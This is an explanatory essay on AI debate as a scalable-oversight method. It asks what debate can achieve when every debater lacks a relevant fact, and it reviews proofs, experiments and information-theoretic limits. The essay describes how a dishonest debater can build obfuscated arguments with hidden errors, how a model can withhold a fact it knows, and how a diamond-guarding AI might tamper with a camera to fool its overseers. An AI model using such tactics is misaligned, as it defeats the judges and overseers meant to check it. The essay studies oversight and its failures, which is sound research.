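# AI debate when every debater lacks the relevant fact

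## How AI debate works and what a shared knowledge gap is

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people overseeing them. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, who decides which of them is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method mainly as a way of training models. If a model is rewarded for winning debates, and honest arguments tend to win, training should make the model more honest.

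Debate is a method in scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can judge a more capable model's work. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the leading protocol in that field. The method relies on at least one debater being able to find the truth and show it to the judge. Sometimes no debater can, because they have a shared knowledge gap, which is a fact relevant to the question that no debater knows or can derive from what the debaters know together.

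Many papers on "multi-agent debate" study a different setup, in which several models exchange answers, revise them, and finish with a vote or a consensus. Group discussion is a better name for this, since it has no judge or winner.

### Why a dispute may be easier to check than an answer

Ordinary supervision works as long as people can do a task themselves, or at least recognise a good result. For example, people can label photographs, and a model can learn to imitate their labels. Few people could control each of a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch an attempt and judge whether it looks right, and a model can learn from those judgments.

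Sometimes people cannot judge the result either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the human judge would then have to decide whether it is real, which may be just as hard. A further statement then has to expose any mistake in the criticism, and so on. In the debate method proposed by Irving and colleagues, two systems continue this exchange, attacking each other's statements until their disagreement narrows to something the judge can check.

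Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program that plays far above human level, recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply, and the two can play on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. One game between strong players is evidence about the recommended move, although the full justification for it involves an enormous tree of games that were never played. Irving and colleagues supported the analogy with a theorem showing that ideal debaters can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE before a judge with limited computing time.

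### The rules and the central claim

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

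Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". After training, users can stop after step 2 and take the answer, because the debates have already shaped what the model says when it expects an opponent.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone).

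"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. A judge who stopped here would pick Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so the judge would favour Bali again. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii partway through, because a debater who changes answers admits that the first one was wrong and loses.

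The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument and ignores other considerations, such as the beaches, the weather in February and the price of the flights. In each turn, a debater adds a fact the judge did not know or had forgotten. If neither debater had known about expedited passport service, the debate would have ended with the passport objection unanswered and the judge content with Alaska.

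### The first experiment

In 2018 language models could not hold a serious argument, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images. Existing systems were also mostly weaker than people, which made it hard to find debaters who reasoned better than their judge. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

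The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw none of it at the start. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the six pixels better.

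The researchers had trained this judge on random sets of six pixels, from which it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies about it. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was chosen. When the liar could adapt its lie during the game, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

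These results show that an opponent's choice of evidence can help a judge who sees very little, which was reasonable to establish first. They cannot show what happens when the debaters lack a relevant fact, because the experiment by design gave the honest debater the right answer. It did not have to recognise the digit and only had to pick good pixels.

Later experiments moved to natural language and mostly kept the same arrangement, called information asymmetry, in which the debaters see a source that the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science fiction stories. Both debaters could read the full story, about 27,700 characters on average. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction,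 the judges could rarely guess the answer in advance, and in 91% of the debates they began with a probability between 45% and 55%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that this starting point matters because a judge who already knows the answer will make any debate look effective.

Michael and colleagues also introduced the usual baseline for debate, consultancy, in which a single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions, with no opponent. The researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The comparison is useful because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, in much everyday use of AI one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The experiments measure how much adding an opponent helps the judge.

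Michael and colleagues describe their experts as people who "have access to the truth but may not accurately report it". That fairly describes the whole experimental tradition, but it assumes an access to the truth that debaters with a shared knowledge gap don't have. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* makes the related criticism that most of the positive findings on debate come from set-ups in which the judge cannot see the reference material, and that hiding a document from a judge is a poor stand-in for a real difference in ability. That criticism concerns what the judge can see. Less attention has gone to whether any of the debaters has the document.

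### Four ways a fact can be missing

Suppose Alice and Bob, now two language models, debate whether patients can safely take a certain drug with a certain food. The judge is a doctor who has never read anything about the combination. A single study shows that it causes harm. How much the debate can help the doctor depends on which of the debaters, if either, knows about the study.

If both models learned about the study in training, only the doctor lacks the fact. The model arguing that the combination is unsafe can cite the study, and the other will struggle to explain it away. The digit experiment and the debates over science fiction stories both have this structure.

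If instead only Bob's training data included the study, Bob has private knowledge, which is something one debater knows and the other does not. He can cite the study to the doctor, who then has to decide whether to believe in a paper that Alice has never heard of. Debate still helps, because without Bob the doctor would have learned nothing about the harm.

A less clear-cut case is one where each debater knows part of the answer. Suppose neither model has seen the study, but Alice knows that the food blocks a certain enzyme in the gut, and Bob knows that the body relies on this enzyme to break down the drug. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the drug will build up in the blood. This is not a shared knowledge gap, because the debaters could infer the danger by combining what they know. However, evidence from group discussion suggests they may fail to do so.

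*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four models must choose whether to evacuate across a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. All four know some facts that make the hill look worst, including a mudslide on its walking trails. Each also holds one fact that the others lack. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts that count against the tunnel. The hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice, but the models can work that out only by pooling their facts. Across the 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single models that had all the facts from the start did so 80.7% of the time. The groups had no judge and no opposing sides,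 so these percentages do not apply directly to debate, but the results show that a group can reach a conclusion without using a relevant fact that one of its models holds.

Finally, the study may have appeared after both models finished training. If neither model can search for it or work out the danger from what it learned, then no participant in the debate has the fact, which is called a shared knowledge gap.

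Young (2026) makes nearly the same distinctions in a mathematical treatment of debate, *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*. The paper classifies debates by whether the models' useful knowledge is shared, one-sided or compositional (the best answer needs parts from both). Young represents each model's knowledge as a region inside a larger space, and debate can reach only what the two regions span together. The formalism has a symbol for what lies outside that span, but none of the three categories covers it.

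The gap in the drug example is ordinary. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's release date as June 9, 2026, so it was about five months behind the medical literature at release. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 debated a study from March 2026 without a search tool, neither would know about it.

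Debaters are more likely to share a knowledge gap when they are closely matched. Irving and colleagues wanted the two sides to be about equally strong, so that neither could tell lies the other couldn't refute. They noted that the easy way to do this is to give both sides the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A recent example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trains language models through debate with an AI judge. It uses shared weights and notes that separate ones would double the memory required. Two copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they also start with the same gaps.

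Pharmacology has a real example of a fact that nobody knew. In 1989 researchers ran a clinical study to see whether alcohol interacts with felodipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure. They used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol, and felodipine levels were unexpectedly high. In a follow-up with one volunteer, the level was more than five times as high with grapefruit juice as with water. *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin (Bioenhancers)* reports that more than 85 drugs have since turned out to interact with the juice. Two excellent pharmacologists debating in 1988 whether to take felodipine with grapefruit juice could have argued at length without discovering the interaction, which was found through an experiment designed to test something else.

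### Ignorance, false belief and silence

Debaters who lack a fact may or may not realise it. Alice and Bob might both know that no one has tested the drug with this food. They can then say so, and Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Alice and Bob may instead have read many older sources that confidently report no food interactions for the drug, so both treat "safe" as settled knowledge. This is a shared false belief, a shared knowledge gap in which the debaters confidently hold the same wrong answer. It is more dangerous than a gap they recognise, because neither debater has reason to raise doubts and the original rules allow both to open with the same wrong answer.

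Not knowing a fact is also different from withholding it. Suppose Bob saw the study in training but argues that the combination is safe and never mentions it. If Alice hasn't seen the study, the doctor reads a transcript that doesn't mention it, just as if neither model knew about it. But in this case Bob does know about the study, and the task is to elicit that information.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named that task in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a security camera will show after each possible course of action, and it chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its workings, and in that sense it knows. Training it to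 report what it knows is hard because people can grade its answers only in cases they understand themselves. In those cases, a system that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would believe.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the work, limits the goal to questions "where the right answer is unambiguous and known by the model". Debate may help with such questions. Young argues that an opponent with independent knowledge can force a model to reveal what it would otherwise withhold. A shared knowledge gap fails the Center's condition that the model know the answer, since even a perfectly honest model cannot report a study it has never encountered.

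Irving and colleagues briefly mentioned this limit. Some questions involve more material than any judge can take in, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the whole internet. For these, they let the debaters reveal small pieces, as in the digit game. They wrote that the pieces must be genuine, and that there is no useful way to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails "if the coin is never revealed". They were concerned about a judge who never sees the coin. In the drug debate, the debaters don't know the relevant fact either, so no rule about revealing evidence would help them.

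## What the proofs about debate assume the debaters can do

The theory of debate comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Each theorem guarantees a correct verdict if the honest debater has certain abilities, and since 2018 researchers have considerably reduced the abilities required. The first theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, while the latest, from October 2026, doesn't require one of the debaters to know which of the opponent's statements are wrong. But all these theorems concern questions whose answers follow from information that the participants already have or can ask for, a condition that fails when the debaters all lack the relevant fact.

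### Unlimited computing power and PSPACE

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question and returns "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of feasible computing, but the debaters are not limited to it.

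The theorem builds on simpler cases. On its own, H can answer only questions in the class P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If a single model proposes a solution x and H checks it, the pair can also answer questions in the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. The answer to a question q is then yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning "there is an x that H accepts".

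Now add an opponent. Alice makes a move x, Bob replies with y, and H decides. Alice can force a win if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which reads "there is a move x such that, for every reply y, H sides with Alice". More turns make a longer formula of the same kind:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as an alternating formula, which Alice and Bob can play as a game.

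"There is a move" means only that a winning move exists. The debaters still have to find it, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited time to search.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the question of how many primes lie below 2ⁿ. Testing one number is quick, but for n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ numbers to test. In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

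A small case shows the whole game. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

1. Alice says that four of her seven primes are below 8. That is true, but it leaves three between 8 and 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half.
2. Alice says that one of the three is between 8 and 11, which leaves two between 12 and 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13.
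3. Alice says that one of the two is 12 or 13, which leaves one for 14 and 15. Bob picks that pair.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime, which leaves 15. Bob picks 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5. Bob wins.

Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't leave it out because her numbers had to add up. Four choices were enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred are enough for 2¹⁰⁰.

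Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. Suppose he can't count primes any faster than the judge can. Alice can arrange her numbers so that exactly one half is wrong at each split. As soon as Bob picks a correct half, she can answer truthfully for the rest of the game and win. If he guesses, he has one chance in two of finding the wrong one at each split, so his chance of winning is one in 16 in the small game and one in 2¹⁰⁰ in the large one. Even if he is sure for some other reason that Alice's total is wrong, his odds don't improve. If Alice is the honest one but can't count either, she has no correct total to defend.

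In the later paper *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge can read so little of the question and the debate that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its claimed output and its two inputs. That is log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. Alice still has to compute the whole circuit and Bob has to check it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe both as "all-powerful".

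### Honest debaters with realistic limits

Real models have limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. These debates cover fewer problems, because the answer must have a complete argument of polynomial length that people could check step by step, given enough time.

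They also changed how the theory represents the judge. Nobody can write out human judgment as an algorithm, so they treat it as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. The oracle also stands for other outside information, such as search results, sensor readings and the output of other software. Debaters and the judge can all consult it, but a debater's query represents a model predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time, while the judge's query needs an answer from a real person.

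In the basic version, Alice writes out her full working. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one question to the oracle. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the working is. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's effort grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T.

One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that meet certain criteria, and run the statistics. Suppose Alice drops a study and Bob objects. People may disagree about whether the study is flawed, so Alice has to state the probability that a person would call it flawed, say three quarters. The judge then asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close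 enough to three quarters.

Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore requires that if every oracle probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × δ, for some constant K. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is small compared with the length of the working.

The honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power, but it has to predict the oracle's answer to any question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this "may attribute too much power" to AI systems. They leave open whether debaters who predict human judgment only approximately could still win, and whether debate would still work if the oracle gave some wrong answers.

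In the caffeine example, the theorem guarantees that Alice carried out her plan properly, given what her search returned. Suppose a large unpublished trial found that caffeine does nothing. Alice searches the literature, doesn't find the trial and reports that caffeine helps. Every step of her working is correct, so Bob has nothing to object to and she deserves to win under the rules.

### Flaws that nobody can find

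Dropping the requirement for a complete written argument would be useful, because some of a model's knowledge may take far too long to write out. In 2018, the hope was that debaters could show that an enormous argument was trustworthy by exploring only a small part of it. Barnes and Christiano tested this with people in *Debate update* (2020). Debaters argued about physics questions before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

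At first, dishonest debaters relied on evasion and ambiguity, and new rules prevented much of this. For instance, a debater could question an opponent's teammate who had not seen the later part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of an earlier statement. The new rules did not prevent obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong. An honest but complicated argument looks much the same to the judge, because a dishonest opponent can make the same objection to it.

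Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can make an error hard to find. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. Bob knows that F is false, but unless he knows whether A is true, he can't tell which assertion to attack. Alice can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement, so the error becomes harder to find with every round.

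A more familiar example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. This is like the prime-counting game, except that Bob can't tell which half is wrong, because he would have to learn something about the factors and no publicly known method can find them in a feasible amount of time.

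The physics arguments were less artificial and just as hard to attack. In the examples that Barnes and Christiano published, there seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without going through every step. They also expanded parts of some honest arguments for comparison. An argument with less than half of it written out already had about 30 steps, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. They thought that level of confidence was probably too much to expect.

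They concluded that debaters with realistic computing power can establish only answers in the class MA. These are answers with a proof of manageable length that a checker using random numbers can verify. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE. They added that experts are often rightly 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check. An expert's confidence may come from having seen many similar cases, but debate is designed to test step-by-step reasoning.

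Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, formalized the problem by allowing "I don't know" as an oracle's answer. One oracle represents human judgment, and a second represents what the debaters know, which includes everything in the first. If the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know" for every step of Alice's argument, she can make up the answers and get exactly one wrong, and Bob has to check them all.

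They also explored a countermeasure in which Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. If she claims to know, he can prove her wrong, because he has the factors. This suggests to the judge that she can't answer such questions in the main debate either. But it works only if Bob can invent questions that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows, and Brown-Cohen and Irving found problems where this is infeasible.

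### Estimating instead of refuting

A protocol from 2025 does not require finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe the corrected version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns them probabilities. Alice then says whether one of his estimates is too high, too low or about right, and picks one subclaim to break down further in the next round. Human judgment decides the last round. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

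Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can find it. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and then Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing even though Bob never found the flaw.

Bob can use the same low estimates against a correct argument that depends on many subclaims all being true. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that can absorb some error, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call ρ-stability. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let some random process change them to z′, so that each individual answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The process may coordinate the errors in any way. Write M(z) for the conclusion that follows from the answers z. The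 step is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such process,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, to be wrong. A process that corrupts a random quarter of the favourable studies makes each of them wrong with probability 1/4 and overturns the majority every time, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, a process that corrupts one at random makes each answer wrong with probability only 1/100, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the paper's six authors found and fixed.

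The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds, whatever Bob does, provided her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim in it. It also shows that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score low and needs not much more computation than hers. This holds even when her argument is unstable and neither debater can answer the subclaims.

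If the debaters recognize that they can't answer the subclaims, Alice's score stays below a known threshold, and developers can see that training has not succeeded. But if the debaters share a false belief, Alice thinks she can answer her subclaims, and Bob may agree with her answers. Only the human judgment in the last round can then show that the answers are wrong, and if the human judges hold the same false belief, Alice gets the same score as an honest debater.

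### Checking a random part of the argument

In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on hers. Li, Xun and colleagues removed both limitations with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that her argument depends too delicately on the answers, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something the judge can settle.

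Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers on a topic support her claim, and that the claim is true if most of the 99 do. If most don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, so a random pick from the 66 has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she had said that 50 papers support the claim, a single error would be enough to overturn her argument, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol rules out arguments that one such error can overturn.

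Li and colleagues measure delicacy in general by fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest such total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, and Alice loses at once if it exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ.

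Over d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. To catch it almost every time, the judge has to run the debate about ρ^d × log n times, where n is the length of the question. This holds for each individual question. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a complete check would cover 970,299 statements, whereas ρ^d is only 64 if ρ is 4.

No other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. To prove this, Li and colleagues take one oracle and construct a second that differs from it only on questions a checker rarely asks, but enough to reverse the final answer. After m questions, a checker's chances of accepting the claim under the two oracles differ by at most m/ρ^d. With m = 0 they don't differ at all, so a checker who never consults the oracle can't tell the two situations apart. (The next section gives a more general limit of this kind.)

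In the 2018 theorem, Bob had to recognise which half of Alice's count was wrong. In the new protocol, he only has to understand how her argument fits together. An honest Alice still has to answer every subclaim correctly. But if she is confidently wrong about a drug, a Bob who knows no pharmacology, or even one who shares her mistake, can expose her as long as he follows the procedure and the oracle has the relevant fact and answers the final questions correctly.

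### Ignorance that more computing cannot cure

In all of these models, the question and the oracle together determine the right answer, so a debater who doesn't know the answer hasn't worked it out. This is computational ignorance, which more computing power could in principle remove. With enough time, Bob could count the primes or factor RSA-2048.

Factual ignorance is different, because the answer doesn't follow from any information the debaters have. The pharmacologists of 1988 could not have worked out the interaction between felodipine and grapefruit juice, however long they thought. Even an honest pharmacologist would not have suspected that anything was wrong, whereas an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument at least knows that something is.

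The theorems remain true in such a case, but they guarantee less than they seem to. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that supervision should give a model the same incentives as unlimited human judgment would. In 1988, even unlimited human judgment would have given no reason to avoid the juice. A debate that reached the same verdict would have met that standard, but the patient would still have taken an unexpectedly high dose.

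The oracle can contain more than people's opinions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras included search results and sensors, and one could add a laboratory. Facts can enter a debate this way, but only if somebody asks for them. In one example from the prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two models argue over a piece of software. They disagree about whether the live system runs the same version of a code library as the documentation describes, which a person can quickly check. But the reviewing model first has to suspect that the versions might differ. The theorems assume that an honest Alice can break the question down into the right subclaims, so they don't address this difficulty.

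The oracle can also be wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) states the usual assumption that the result would be safe if people could answer every question in the full argument, and that debate is needed only because answering them all would be impractical. If people are systematically wrong about something, the argument has to get around the error by asking them different questions. For example, doctors who wrongly believe that a drug has no food interactions may still answer correctly when asked which enzyme breaks it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how debate might support a claim of safety, lists good human input as a separate requirement because debate relies on human answers.

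Irving proposes a partial remedy, which assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming which ones. Bob may then overwrite the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such change. One difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring ε, because people may be right about nearly everything they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions on which people are nearly always wrong.

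Chen, Kalai and Xi, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which they think may be unrealistic. A shared false belief can break this assumption, since both models can then be sincere and wrong. The paper's proofs need only one model, but the method still relies on an oracle, such as human judgment or the web, to supply facts that the model's reasoning depends on.

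Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many questions have no known answer to compare against. Irving replied that for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, which researchers can use to estimate how often ordinary judges go wrong. In 1988 a larger team of pharmacologists would have read the same papers and given the same answer about grapefruit juice, so researchers using this method would have counted that answer as correct.

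## What happens when no debater has the fact

Debaters argue from what they know, and a debate gives the judge only their arguments, so their knowledge limits what the debate can reveal. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, defines this limit exactly and shows where a debate can still help.

### A ceiling on what the transcript can carry

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and hides it, and the question is which side came up. With no clue, the uncertainty is one bit, the standard unit. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty of this kind. Mutual information, written I, measures how much a clue reduces it on average:

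I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the right answer, X is the clue, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after seeing the clue. A clear photograph of the coin gives one bit. A reading that is right 70% of the time gives about 0.12 bits, and the day's weather gives none.

Now let K be everything that Alice and Bob know between them, and let T be the transcript of their debate. They may lie, leave things out or choose words at random, but the coin can influence what they write only through K. In symbols:

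Y → K → T

This is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. Every such chain obeys the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; K)

The transcript T cannot contain more information about the right answer Y than the debaters' combined knowledge K. Someone who already has K learns nothing more about Y from T, so K and T together contain exactly as much information about Y as K alone. Together they also contain at least as much as T alone, so T can't contain more than K.

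If the debaters know nothing about how the coin landed, both sides of the inequality are zero. This is the unrevealed coin that Irving and colleagues said nobody could usefully debate. However well Alice and Bob argue, they would argue the same way whichever side had come up. The inequality concerns averages, so one of them may still guess right about a particular coin, but no way of debating makes the guesses better than chance over many coins.

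Debaters can also fail to convey relevant facts that they do have. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) treat debate as a communication channel as well as a way of checking claims. They point out that debaters who make only correct claims still choose which ones to present and in what order, so a judge can reach a correct verdict without having heard everything relevant.

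### A related limit for group discussion

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applies the same inequality to group discussion. The models receive some evidence E, write first answers O⁰, and then revise them over several rounds to give O¹, O² and so on. If each round depends only on the one before, information about the evidence can't increase:

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

A summary of a summary behaves in the same way, because whatever the first summary left out is gone.

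Shin states four conditions: the models share the same weights, they receive the evidence only once, each round uses only the previous round's output, and the protocol combines the models' outputs symmetrically. The first matters least. Shin notes that even with different models, the discussion can't contain more information about the evidence than the first answers did, as long as nobody brings the evidence back in.

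Judged debate differs from the setting of Shin's theorem in two ways. The theorem concerns how much of the supplied evidence survives, whereas a judge wants the right answer, and evidence can be misleading. Also, the transcript keeps every earlier statement and the debaters still have their knowledge in every round, so information can build up as the debate goes on. Shin proves a second theorem for protocols of this kind, which keep the earlier output and add something drawn directly from the evidence. The ceiling on information still applies to judged debate, but information need not be steadily lost.

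Shin also claims that information always falls when a round merges different outputs, as a vote does. This is slightly too strong, because merging "it is heads" with "the coin shows heads" loses no information about the coin. But the result of a vote between two options can carry at most one bit, however much evidence the voters read.

In Shin's main experiment, GPT-4o assessed 300 scientific claims, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how far the supplied evidence supported the model's reasoning. A single model scored 0.349. Group discussion with a majority vote scored 0.006, although accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.6%. Much of the drop in the score is due to the format, because a bare verdict contains no reasoning to support. A protocol that returned to the evidence during the discussion scored 0.343, but its accuracy was 48.2%. Shin acknowledges that this protocol "cannot supply knowledge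 the model does not have".

### What debate can still add

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard an answer is to compute. For example, whether 8,633 is prime follows from the number itself, so in this theory anyone who has read the question already has all the information. A judge without a calculator may still not know the answer. If Bob writes 89 × 97, the judge can multiply the two numbers and see that 8,633 is not prime.

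Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, capture this difference by fixing a set of prediction methods, 𝒱, that an observer is able to use. Usable information is the improvement in the observer's best predictions once the clue is available:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

An encrypted message, for example, contains the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information, even though processing can't increase ordinary mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly shows how computation can create information for observers with limited computing power.

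Debaters can help a judge answer a question only if what they know bears on the answer. Xu and colleagues prove that a clue carries no usable information about an answer if the two are statistically independent.

Debaters can also combine what they know. Suppose Alice sees one coin, Bob sees another, and the question is whether the two match. Neither debater alone has any information about the answer, but together they can determine it. The ceiling depends on the debaters' joint knowledge, so here it is one bit.

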